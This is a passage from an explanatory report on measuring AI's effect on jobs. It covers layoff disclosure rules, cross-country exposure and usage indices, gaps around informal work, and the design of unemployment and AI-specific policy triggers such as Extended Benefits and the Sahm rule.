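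Companies have good reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, a practice critics call "AI washing". Investors may welcome cuts that look like modernization but punish cuts that look like a response to falling sales or past over-hiring. A company that sells AI has a further motive, because blaming AI for its own layoffs advertises its product.

Other companies have reasons not to mention AI when they explain job cuts. Blaming AI can anger customers, unions and politicians, and alarm the remaining employees. Amazon said it was reducing bureaucracy when it cut more than 30,000 roles between October 2025 and early 2026, while also investing heavily in AI, according to Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*. That explanation may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

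In March 2025, New York State added a box to its official layoff notice for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoffs. Those who tick it are asked to name the technology, such as AI or robots. Employers with at least 50 full-time workers in the state must file the notice before a mass layoff. Press reports in early 2026 said that no employer had ticked the box. The contrast with public announcements suggests that employers' answers depend heavily on who is asking, and they may be more cautious on a government form than in a call with investors.

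The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, the bill that Senators Hawley and Warner introduced in November 2025, would go further. Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department could extend the rule to some private companies. They would have to give four numbers:

- employees they laid off substantially because of AI
- people they hired because of AI
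- positions they decided not to fill because of AI
- employees they were retraining because of AI

Regular reports from the same companies would be clearly better than press releases. But the word "substantially" gives employers a lot of discretion. Suppose a bank closes a 200-person call center after a chatbot cut calls by 30 percent, a contractor abroad offered to take the remaining calls, and profits fell. The bank could defensibly report 200 layoffs due to AI, or 60, or none.

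Questions about tasks would be easier to answer honestly than questions about motives. Officials could use the form to ask employers what the laid-off employees' main tasks were. Six months later, they could ask whether other employees, a contractor or software now did those tasks, or whether nobody did. They could then compare the answers with payroll and purchasing records. The bank would report 30 percent of the calls as automated and 70 percent as outsourced, whatever reasons it had given for the layoffs.

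### Jobs that employers never create

Most of the evidence on young workers points to reduced hiring, which layoff reports don't count. Suppose a call center has 100 representatives and 30 quit each year. If software takes over a tenth of the work, the manager can hire 20 replacements instead of 30. Ten jobs are gone, but nobody has received a layoff notice or filed for unemployment benefits, and the ten people who would have been hired don't know it.

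Unemployment statistics can miss people who never get a job in an occupation exposed to AI. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found fewer young workers in exposed occupations but no rise in unemployment among them. Statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who never becomes a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. She may be working in a shop or have gone back to college. A flat unemployment rate in exposed occupations is therefore weak evidence that AI has done no harm.

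*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow job losses in California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI. Claims are timely and don't depend on an employer's explanation for a layoff, but people generally need a work history to qualify, so the tracker leaves out most first-time job seekers.

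The Senate bill's count of unfilled positions would include some of this. A manager can report cancelling an advertised job, but probably can't report the jobs at a second office that would have opened without AI. A start-up that has never had more than five employees, because AI does the work of ten more, has no vacancy to report. Researchers can estimate such losses only by comparing actual hiring with what they think would have happened otherwise, which again relies on the assumptions of the exposure test.

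### Automation without job loss, and the reverse

AI can automate tasks without eliminating jobs, so even a perfect count of the jobs it had eliminated would not give the automated share. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. If a chatbot now does some of their earlier tasks completely, those tasks are automated even though the workers kept their jobs. In a study of more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues found that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent in European firms with no fall in employment.

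AI's effect on a firm's employment depends largely on why the firm uses it. In a European Central Bank study, firms that used AI to cut labor costs hired less and laid off more people, but only 15 percent of AI-using firms gave that as a motive, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). If two firms automated the same tasks, one might dismiss the staff while the other gave them new work.

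People can also lose their jobs because of AI when it hasn't taken over any of their tasks. A news site may lay off reporters because readers now get summaries from a chatbot instead of visiting the site, even though the chatbot does none of the reporting. A software company may cut its sales staff to pay for data centers, or freeze hiring because its directors expect more from AI than it can yet do. All of these employers could truthfully report that AI was the reason.

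A layoff register would record no AI job losses at a company that automates a tenth of its work and moves the affected staff to a new product. It would record them at a company that dismisses a tenth of its staff to pay for AI chips and drops their projects, even though that company has automated nothing.

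## Comparing countries

Few countries have employment records as detailed as Denmark's, so researchers who compare many countries usually take a shortcut. They give each occupation the same exposure score everywhere, often one built from US task ratings, and let only the mix of occupations vary:

**national exposure = sum over all occupations of (share of workers in the occupation × its exposure score)**

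Suppose office workers score 0.5 and manual workers 0.1. A country with 60 percent of its workers in offices scores 0.34, and one with 15 percent scores 0.16. The calculation needs only a table of employment by occupation, which most governments publish. But it assumes that a bookkeeper does the same tasks in Stockholm and Kampala, and that businesses in both cities could automate them equally easily. If half of the second country's exposed office work cannot be automated because the records exist only on paper, its score should be about 0.12.

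### One set of scores for 141 countries

*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 141 countries. Its occupation scores come from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO). ILO researchers started with a Polish database of 29,753 tasks and asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of them. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model predicted scores for the remaining tasks. National exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, with India at 0.22 and the United States at 0.32.

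The white-collar share of employment alone explains 91 percent of the variation in these scores between countries. In Burundi, where only 3 percent of workers have white-collar jobs, 69 percent of the national score comes from subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers, whose occupation scores low but employs a large share of the workforce. Burundi's score of 0.14 is therefore not evidence that AI could soon do a good part of the country's work.

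Replacing the ILO's scores with the 2023 US ratings barely changes the order of countries (the rank correlation is 0.99). But both versions use the same employment figures and assume that an occupation is the same in every country, so their agreement isn't evidence for that assumption.

Whether a measure counts workers or wages matters more. White-collar jobs make up 61 percent of employment in the United States and 14 percent in India, a ratio of more than four to one. They account for 74 percent of wages in the United States and 30 percent in India, a ratio of less than two and a half to one.

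The International Monetary Fund (IMF) used the same approach in its 2024 study *Gen-AI* and estimated that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 26 percent in low-income countries. Its index also separates exposed jobs in which AI is likely to help the worker from those in which AI might replace the worker. The distinction is useful, but the IMF, too, gives an occupation the same score in every country.

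### Different tasks under the same job title

Surveys that ask people what they do at work can test whether occupations are alike across countries, but only a few countries collect detailed task data regularly, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. The main alternatives are PIAAC, a survey of adult skills in mostly rich countries, and the World Bank's STEP survey, which covers some developing ones.

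Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, use such surveys to adjust Felten's exposure index for 108 countries. They find that workers in low-income countries are about 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed than those in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation do different tasks. An accountant in a poor country, for example, may spend the day on cash books and receipts, while one in a rich country analyzes data. An earlier version of the paper, *Workers' exposure to AI across development* (2025), attributed about 47 percent of the variation between countries to differences in the tasks workers do, and found that these differences mattered most in highly skilled occupations.

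*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) finds that workers in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks, even in occupations that the usual indices rate as highly exposed, so those indices overstate what generative AI can do there. The paper also finds that developing countries have less work that AI could automate but about as much that it could augment. Poor internet access may stop their workers from benefiting from augmentation, so job losses could come before the productivity gains.

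These studies make a strong case against using one score per occupation, but their own figures are partly estimates. Lewandowski and colleagues had no survey for many countries, so they predicted those countries' scores by regression from countries that had one. The poorest countries, where the correction matters most, are the least likely to have a survey.

### The Global Automation Atlas

A task survey still can't show whether a local business would gain by automating a task, because that also depends on wages, equipment, electricity and digital records. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) try to include these conditions in *Global Automation Atlas*. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models, rate 18,797 O\*NET tasks separately for each of 124 economies, producing about 2.3 million ratings. A task counts as exposed if technology already in use could do a significant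 part of it cheaply and reliably enough that typical employers in that country would need less labor.

By this definition, the share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. The shortcut of applying US ratings to other countries can greatly overstate exposure in low-income countries. There, 43.2 percent of task-country pairs (one task in one country) count as exposed under the US rating but not under the local one, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income countries. In a typical low-income country, more than half of all tasks would therefore count as exposed under US ratings, compared with about 15 percent under local ones.

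Some tasks get similar ratings everywhere. According to the model's explanations, ordinary software can calculate bills in Burundi as well as in Saudi Arabia, and no machine can dress wounds in either Greece or Somalia. But securities trading is rated highly automatable in Australia and not in Burundi, which lacks high-volume electronic markets. Such differences also change which occupations look most exposed. On average, high-income countries share seven of their ten most exposed occupations with the United States, and low-income countries share fewer than five.

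The headline percentages cover every kind of automation, including robots and payroll programs, so they are easy to misread. Garg and colleagues separately record whether AI is essential to automating a task, and they find that it is for 6 percent of tasks in low-income countries and 43 percent in high-income ones. The gap between rich and poor countries is therefore about sevenfold for AI, compared with less than fourfold for automation in general.

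The percentages also give every task equal weight. Since the task list is American, a task done by a few thousand specialists in China counts as much as one done by millions of farmers, so 61.6 percent is not the share of Chinese work that machines could do. The shortcut accounts for a country's mix of jobs but ignores local conditions, while the Atlas's headline figure does the opposite. Garg and colleagues combine the two for 91 countries and find that richer countries still tend to score higher, although some countries' scores change considerably.

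### How much a language model knows about South Sudan

For each rating, the model received only a short description of the task and the name of the country, with no figures on wages, power cuts or the number of firms with computers. It had to distinguish South Sudan from Kenya using its training data, which probably contain far more about offices in California than offices in Juba.

Garg and colleagues test the ratings by predicting what technology firms use in countries they had left out when fitting their model.

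| Test | Typical error with fixed scores | Typical error with Atlas scores | Countries where the Atlas did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of European firms using AI | 11.7 points | 10.8 points | 19 of 23 |
| Sophistication of firms' technology, mostly in developing countries | 13.1 points | 11.4 points | 11 of 12 |

*Typical error is the root-mean-square error. In the European test, the Atlas scores were added to the fixed ones; in the other, they replaced them.*

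The second test is easier to pass than it looks, because the fixed scores contained no information about countries. Any indicator of development, such as income per head, might also have improved the predictions. The European test is harder because the comparison model already included the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which scores countries on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The Atlas still reduced the error, but only by about 8 percent.

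Neither test supports the ratings of particular kinds of work within a country. When Garg and colleagues remove the average differences between countries, industries and business functions from the second test, the Atlas explains less than 0.1 percent of the remaining variation. In Claude's usage records, people use Claude relatively more for tasks that the Atlas rates as exposed in their country, but the standardized association is only 0.02 for single tasks, rising to about 0.2 for broad categories of work.

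In 75 percent of cases, a second language model, from OpenAI, agreed with the first on whether a task was exposed. The comparison used only ratings made without naming a country, so it doesn't show whether two models would agree about South Sudan. The results may also change between releases. In April 2026, the Global Automation Atlas' *Key Findings* described exposure in many countries as leaning toward augmentation, while the October paper finds that in every country, tasks where technology would only replace labor outnumber those where it would only assist. Different definitions could explain the change, since the April page describes exposure to AI and the October paper covers all automation.

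The Atlas is good evidence that US ratings exaggerate exposure in poor countries, but weak evidence about any particular task in a particular poor country. A better test would have employers and workers in a dozen countries rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's answers. Garg and colleagues call for checks against local evidence.

### Adoption surveys in Europe and the OECD

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms about AI in much the same way across Europe, which makes its survey one of the best sources for comparing countries. It found that in 2024 about 25 percent of Belgian firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with about 6 percent of Polish ones. Yet Murugan and colleagues' exposure scores, which reflect the kinds of jobs in each country, are almost identical, at 0.323 for Belgium and 0.317 for Poland.

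The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compiles AI adoption rates for countries both in and outside Europe, but it relies on national surveys with different questions. The St. Louis Fed's estimate suggests that European-style questions would double the reported US rate. If so, a twofold gap between the United States and a European country could come entirely from differences in the survey questions.

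### AI use by country

One advantage of company records is that they apply the same method to every country where people use the product. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic found that the United States accounted for 21.6 percent of Claude use, followed by India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic adjusts for population by dividing a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. On this measure, Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea lead.

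Income explains much of the difference in Claude use between countries. A country with 1 percent higher GDP per head has, on average, 0.7 percent more Claude use per head, so a country twice as rich would have about 60 percent more use per head. Exposure scores also predict usage well, but Murugan and colleagues find that they add almost nothing to the prediction once income and the white-collar share are known.

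People in countries that use Claude less tend to hand over whole tasks more often, so a country could rank low on use but high on the automated share of that use. Anthropic reports that each 1 percent rise in use per head goes with roughly a 3 percent fall in automation, after adjusting for the mix of tasks. That ratio can't hold across countries whose use differs many times over. Anthropic isn't sure why automation is higher where use is lower, but suggests that early adopters may be more comfortable with automation.

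Several things distort these comparisons:

- **Availability.** Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their products in China, so their records say almost nothing about the world's second-largest economy.
- **Domestic models.** Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use any of 19 AI services, including China's DeepSeek and Russia's GigaChat. This is much broader than one company's records, but the list leaves out Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots.
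- **Hidden locations.** Someone in a blocked country may connect through a virtual private network, which makes the request appear to come from elsewhere. Depending on how the company filters its data, the request then counts toward the wrong country or none.
- **Language.** Brazilians use Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average. Some of that use exists only because so much business and software is in English. Models also tend to work less well in languages with little training data, which discourages people from using them.

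OpenAI publishes countries' ranks instead of their rates of use, so readers can't tell whether the fifth and tenth countries are almost equal or far apart.

Work for foreign clients is harder to measure because even perfect usage records might assign automation to the wrong country. If a programmer in Bangalore uses Claude to write software for a New York bank, the use counts toward India, which is reasonable because the task belonged to a worker there. But if the bank replaces a call center in Manila with software that it runs in Virginia, the usage appears in the United States, while the hours of work disappear in the Philippines. An automated share for the Philippines should include those hours, but Philippine usage records won't show them. Statisticians would have to ask the bank where people used to do the work.

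Automation abroad can also affect a country's income even if none of the country's own work is automated. Tajikistan's exposure score is only 0.222, but workers abroad sent home money equal to 48 percent of its GDP in 2024, mostly from Russia, which scores 0.298. Murugan and colleagues calculate that including these payments raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300. That seems high, since a simple average with a 48 percent weight on the payments would give about 0.26. Both figures describe a risk to household incomes, so neither should be included in an estimate of how much work in Tajikistan has been automated.

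### Informal work and missing statistics

More than half of the world's workers have informal jobs, outside registered businesses or without legal and social protection. Most of the instruments described so far miss them. A woman who sells phone cases from a market stall isn't in payroll records or a survey of firms with ten employees. If she starts using a chatbot to answer customers, only the AI company will have a record of it, and that record won't show her job. Estimates of the labor share are also less reliable where many people work for themselves.

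Task lists fit informal work badly too. O\*NET describes American occupations, in which different people often buy stock, keep accounts and serve customers, whereas a stallholder does all three. Garg and colleagues find that countries with more informal work have a smaller share of exposed tasks, but that AI would replace labor, rather than assist it, in a larger share of those exposed tasks. The second pattern reverses when they compare countries with similar incomes, so it may have more to do with poverty than with informality.

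Many governments also lack the statistics that even the shortcut requires. The ILO had some data on employment by occupation for 167 countries, but Murugan and colleagues could use only 141. Of the other 26, six had unreliable data, 18 used outdated or very broad occupational categories, and two had no usable breakdown. The data range from 2009 to 2025, though most are from 2024 or 2025. Even the usable categories are coarse, with one including both lawyers and musicians.

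Household surveys are probably the best way to fill these gaps, because interviewers can reach people whose employers don't appear on any register. Most countries already run a labor force survey, and adding questions about task hours every two or three years would cost much less than building a new business survey. Rich and poor countries could also then be compared using the same unit, hours of work, instead of one country's task list.

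### Four countries, three orders

Several indicators have figures for Israel, Singapore, the United States and India from about the same period, and the countries' ranking depends heavily on the indicator.

| Indicator | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure score, mostly 2024–2025 employment data | Singapore (0.368) | Israel (0.333) | United States (0.323) | India (0.217) |
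| Claude use per working-age person, 2025 | Israel | Singapore | United States | India |
| Total Claude use, 2025 | United States | India | Israel and Singapore, both outside the top five | |

*Exposure scores from Murugan and colleagues; usage from Anthropic.*

The first two rows differ only in the order of Israel and Singapore. India moves from last to second when countries are ranked by total use, because its working-age population is more than four times that of the United States. If we multiplied the exposure scores by the number of workers, India would come first. Totals are better for judging where the most work might change, and figures per person for judging how deeply AI has entered an economy.

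China can't be placed in any row of this table. The Atlas ranks it first in the world for automatable tasks, but the ILO doesn't have detailed enough occupation data for it, and Claude isn't available there.

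## Using an indicator to trigger domestic policy

A government that acts on its own statistics doesn't need them to be comparable with another country's. It can pass a law containing a trigger, a rule that starts or stops a policy when an indicator crosses a stated level. The United States already extends unemployment benefits this way, and in 2026 AI companies and politicians proposed similar rules for job losses caused by AI. The main appeal is speed, since Congress may take months to agree on a response to a sudden rise in unemployment.

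### What a trigger needs

The indicator's definition has to stay the same after the law passes. A trigger set at 15 percent on the Census Bureau's AI adoption rate would have fired in November 2025 only because the Bureau had reworded its survey question.

The data also have to arrive while the policy can still help. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the unemployment rate for November 2026 on December 4. The Census Bureau's planned figures on what firms spend on AI will probably take years.

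Large revisions can make a trigger fire late or by mistake. The official estimate of US job growth in September 2026 was 60,000 until early December, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut it to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). A rule that pays out when monthly job growth falls below 50,000 would have fired two months late. Estimates of the unemployment rate are steadier because the Bureau normally revises them only once a year, when it updates its seasonal adjustments.

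The indicator should be hard to manipulate for people who gain or lose from the policy. This rules out most unaudited numbers that companies report about themselves.

A policy trigger has to identify the cause of job losses only when the policy depends on that cause. A bookkeeper who has lost her job needs to pay the rent whether the reason was AI, imports or a recession, so a rule that extends unemployment benefits only has to detect that jobs are scarce. But a rule that limits how fast firms adopt AI makes sense only if AI is causing the losses.

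### Proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alex Bores

The *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) sorts possible US policies into three tiers and uses the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger".

| Tier | Unemployment rate | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 percent | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants |
| 2 | About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, relief payments, help for the hardest-hit industries |
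| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and new taxes to pay for it |

Only the second tier works much like a trigger. Anthropic wants the Tier 1 investment accounts to start before any disruption is visible, so that they have time to grow. Tier 3 has no numerical threshold, and "historical peaks" could refer to several levels of US unemployment, which reached 10.0 percent in October 2009, nearly 15 percent in April 2020 and about 25 percent in 1933. Anthropic says it isn't yet ready to advocate specific policies for that tier.

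Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, so about 10 million more people would have to be out of work for it to reach the 10 percent level. Even the largest loss that Meng and Chen's comparison couldn't rule out, 2 to 3 million jobs, would raise the rate by less than 2 points.

A proposal in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) is much vaguer. Cash, training and wage insurance would expand automatically when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds", so using the trigger would require showing that AI caused the disruption. The summary doesn't name an indicator or a level, and OpenAI presents all twenty ideas as a starting point for discussion.

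Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI Dividend" while running for Congress. His policy memo describes direct payments that start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, names three possible triggers:

- a sustained fall in labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one
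- wage compression in the sectors AI affects
- a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth

Bores wants the program to respond to real-world conditions instead of political discretion, but "sustained", "rapid" and "affected" leave a lot to discretion until someone attaches numbers to them. By late 2026, a supporter could have argued that the first and third conditions already held, because labor force participation had slipped to 61.8 percent and productivity was growing much faster than employment. An opponent could have attributed the drop in participation to retirements and said that nobody had shown AI was causing the gap between productivity and employment growth.

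### Unemployment or automation

Anthropic's main trigger measures unemployment, not automation. It could stay off while AI took over a large share of the country's tasks if the workers found other work, and unemployment from other causes could set it off in a year when AI took over no tasks.

The best argument for this choice is that nobody knows whom AI will hurt. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* asks readers to imagine that Congress had created wage subsidies for radiologists after Hinton's 2016 warning. Demand for radiologists grew instead. Unemployment insurance would have spent nothing on them, and it would have been available to anyone who did lose their job. Anthropic adds that the unemployment rate is regularly measured and widely understood, which makes it harder for politicians to dispute whether the trigger has fired.

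Unemployment can also fall because people leave the labor force. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet the rate dropped by a tenth of a point because about 178,000 people left the labor force. The labor force shrank by 1 million over the year. If all of those people had stayed and counted as unemployed, the rate would have been about 4.6 percent, which is an upper limit on the effect. AI needn't have been the cause. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker points to near-zero net immigration and says recent job growth has been fast enough to keep unemployment from rising.

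The unemployment rate also doesn't capture falling pay. A translator might keep her job but earn half as much because clients now pay her only to correct a machine's draft. Anthropic recommends watching labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income too, but doesn't say what levels should prompt action.

Policymakers would need to choose the data series for a wage trigger carefully. Rainey notes that in the monthly jobs report, hourly wages grew 3 percent over the year to November while prices rose 3.7 percent. In the productivity statistics, hourly pay including benefits grew faster than prices over the year to the third quarter. A policy triggered by a fall in real pay would have taken effect under the first measure but not the second.

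A trigger that fires regardless of what caused the unemployment will also fire in ordinary recessions. For unemployment benefits this is an advantage, since people laid off in a recession need them too. But Anthropic also says that, at Tier 2 levels of disruption, it would support government rules and incentives that manage the pace of displacement at individual firms. If that policy had existed in October 2009, when a financial crisis had pushed unemployment to 10 percent, the trigger could have led the government to slow automation, which had little to do with the crisis, and perhaps to slow the recovery too.

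An AI-specific trigger would avoid this mistake, and it could respond to damage too small to move the national rate. But it would be hard to agree on a threshold. If it were a 10-point employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' unadjusted estimate would trigger payments, but their fully adjusted estimate would not.

Different policies need different triggers. Unemployment alone is a good enough reason to extend benefits. Before restricting AI, a government should also want evidence that AI caused the unemployment, even if that evidence takes longer to gather and people still argue about it.

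### Extended Benefits

The closest American precedent is Extended Benefits, a program Congress created in 1970. Regular unemployment insurance lasts up to 26 weeks in most states, and Extended Benefits adds up to 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment gets high enough. But Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese write in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* that the program has played "almost no role" in delivering timely support during recessions.

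One reason is the choice of indicator. The trigger that every state must use relies on the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people claiming regular benefits divided by the number of jobs that unemployment insurance covers. This rate has to reach 5 percent and be at least 20 percent above its average for the same period in the previous two years. Nationally, it peaked at 3.3 percent in the 1990–91 recession and 3.0 percent in the 2001 recession, so few states came close. Most unemployed people don't claim benefits, and in 2018 only 28 percent received them.

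States may also adopt a trigger that takes effect when the ordinary unemployment rate reaches 6.5 percent. But they normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks of benefits, so many have declined. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, writing before the pandemic, found that no more than 11 states had ever had this trigger at one time, except in 2009–13, when the federal government paid the full cost.

Even where the optional trigger exists, it can switch off too soon. It requires the unemployment rate to be at least 10 percent above the lower of its levels at the same time of year in the previous two years. Suppose unemployment in a state jumps from 5 to 10 percent and stays there. After two years, both earlier rates are also 10 percent, so the extra benefits end unless unemployment reaches 11 percent. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress temporarily extended the comparison to three years.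 The two-year rule would be especially harmful if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, because unemployment would rise and then stay high.

The pandemic exposed a different flaw. The insured rate leaves out people who have moved from regular benefits to an extension, so it falls as long-term unemployment grows. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, by Bell, Hedin and colleagues, reports that Minnesota's official rate fell to 4.80 percent in late 2020, just under the threshold, although 7.41 percent of the labor force was still claiming benefits of some kind. Extended Benefits stopped in December, when 25,302 people were collecting them. The program ended the same way in 33 states and territories between the fall of 2020 and April 2021.

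Leaving the decision to Congress has not worked much better. Congress passes emergency extensions of unemployment benefits in most recessions, but the 1991 and 2002 extensions began after the recessions had ended. So a badly designed trigger is a reason to fix the design rather than abandon triggers.

A bill from 2025 would fix most of these problems, according to Senator Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025). The federal government would pay the full cost, the count of claimants would include people on extensions, and benefits would start when average unemployment over three months reached 5.5 percent, whatever it had been in earlier years. The bill would also create an allowance of $250 a week for job seekers whom regular insurance doesn't cover, including people looking for their first job. That matters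 for AI, since most of the evidence of harm so far concerns young people whom employers didn't hire. Under the current rules, Extended Benefits is not active in any state, according to CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*

### The Sahm rule

The same bill has a second trigger that responds to a rise in unemployment instead of a high level. It fires when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months. This is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 to start automatic payments to households early in a recession.

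The rule would have caught every US recession since 1970 within months of its start. In the summer of 2024, it signaled a recession when unemployment reached 4.3 percent, but none followed. Part of the rise came from more people looking for work, including recent immigrants, rather than from layoffs. The signal was a false alarm for a program meant to fight recessions, but not necessarily for other policies, because some people were finding it harder to get a job.

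For AI, the bigger risk is that the Sahm rule never fires. Suppose AI raises unemployment by a steady 0.4 points a year, starting from 4 percent. The current average is then always 0.4 points above its low of the past 12 months, just short of the threshold. After ten years unemployment would be 8 percent, and the rule would still not have fired. A trigger at a fixed level of 5.5 percent would fire after a little less than four years. The bill uses both triggers, so it could respond to either a sudden or a slow rise in unemployment.

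### Aid that depends on the cause

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the main American precedent for helping workers according to why they lost their jobs. Congress created it in 1962 for people who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports, and it later covered some jobs that moved abroad. It offered longer unemployment benefits, training, help with moving, and extra income for older workers who took lower-paid jobs. Critics called the eligibility rules too narrow and said the help came too late. Congress let the program lapse in 2022, and only workers with approved petitions still receive benefits.

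Andrew Dunn, a law student writing on the labor law site OnLabor, acknowledges these criticisms but wants a version for AI. He suggests that states could enroll workers automatically when their employer files a mass layoff notice, so that workers wouldn't have to petition. If every notice counted, the program would cover layoffs regardless of cause. Limiting it to notices that mention AI would make it depend on employers' own explanations, and New York's experience suggests that few employers would cite AI.

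In a case like the bank described earlier, officials would have to decide whether 60 of the 200 call center workers should get help because a chatbot had cut calls by 30 percent. If so, they would also have to choose which 60, even though all 200 did the same work and left on the same day.

Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns against repeating this design. It objects to OpenAI's idea of temporary support for "industry-specific displacement" and argues for strengthening programs that help every unemployed worker. The best defense of aid tied to a cause is that it can be more generous. A government that can't afford two years of retraining for everyone who loses a job might afford it for a few hundred thousand people. Defenders can also argue that those who profit from a change owe something to those it harms, which is how Congress justified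 compensating workers for freer trade. But a government could give the same generous help to any industry or region with a sudden rise in unemployment, without requiring anyone to prove the cause.

### False alarms and missed effects

A hypothetical index illustrates the statistical problem with an AI-specific trigger. Each quarter, a statistical office estimates the percentage of jobs that AI has eliminated, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of its estimates fall within 0.5 points of the truth. Payments to workers start when the index rises above 1%.

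If AI has eliminated no jobs, the threshold is two standard errors above the true value, and the index crosses it by chance in 2.3 percent of quarters. Over ten years, or 40 quarters, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.977⁴⁰, or about 60 percent, if the errors are independent.

Requiring two consecutive quarters above the threshold cuts the ten-year risk to about 2 percent. But the stricter rule also misses more real effects.

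| True share of jobs eliminated | Chance of crossing in one quarter | Chance of crossing in two consecutive quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 16 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 1.0 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 1.5 percent | 84 percent | 71 percent |
| 2.0 percent | 98 percent | 96 percent |

If AI really had eliminated 1 percent of jobs, which in the United States would be more than 1.5 million, only one in four pairs of consecutive quarters would pass the stricter test. Under that test, payments would have a 50 percent chance of starting within a year and a 79 percent chance of starting within two. Under the one-quarter rule, the chance of starting within a year would be 94 percent.

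Waiting for a second quarter helps only if the errors are independent, and errors in estimates of AI's effect probably aren't. If researchers fail to adjust for remote work in March, they will make the same mistake in June. If AI has eliminated no jobs but this mistake adds 0.5 points to every estimate, the chance that the two-quarter rule is triggered at least once in ten years rises from about 2 percent to about 58 percent. The standard error does not include this bias because it measures only random noise.

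The assumed standard error may also be too low, since Meng and Chen couldn't rule out a loss of between 1 and 2 percent of US employment.

Small errors in the index would matter less if the policy grew gradually as the index rose. Suppose payments start when the index reaches 0.5 and rise evenly until they reach the full amount at 1.5. An error of 0.1 points then changes a payment by a tenth of the full amount. With a single threshold at 1.0, the same error can decide whether people receive everything or nothing. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* recommends policies that governments can scale to AI's effects, because overreacting and preparing too little are both harmful.

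### Manipulating the number

Companies have far more control over their own reports than over the unemployment rate, which comes from a national household survey. If a tax depended on the automation share in Claude's usage records, Anthropic could lower its bill by changing the classifier or by building a product that splits a job into small calls. It might also do either for good technical reasons, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the tax was the motive. Similarly, employers who had to pay for each layoff due to AI would report other reasons for their layoffs.

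Governments can also influence a trigger without altering the statistics. A state that makes benefits hard to claim lowers its insured unemployment rate. In 2018, about 11 percent of the short-term unemployed received regular benefits in North Carolina, compared with 63 percent in New Jersey. At those rates, short-term unemployment would have to reach roughly 46 percent in North Carolina before the insured rate hit 5 percent, but only about 8 percent in New Jersey. The real gap would be smaller because more people claim benefits in a recession, but the trigger still depends partly on how a state administers benefits.

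A government that doesn't want to pay could also change the definition of the indicator, delay its publication or cut the survey's budget. The law could name the exact data series, require the statistical office to run the old and new versions side by side after any change, and specify what happens if a release is late. Using two indicators from different sources would help too, because someone would have to manipulate both.

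Sharp thresholds also affect behavior when everyone reports truthfully. If a tax started when a company reported 100 layoffs due to AI, some companies would stop at 99. A charge that rises with each layoff gives them no reason to stop at a particular number, although they would still want to report fewer.

### Taxes on AI use

A government can tax AI without estimating the automated share, but it needs a taxable base, meaning something it can count and make companies pay for. Anthropic lists tokens, computing power and revenue as possible bases. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies already count them to bill their largest customers.

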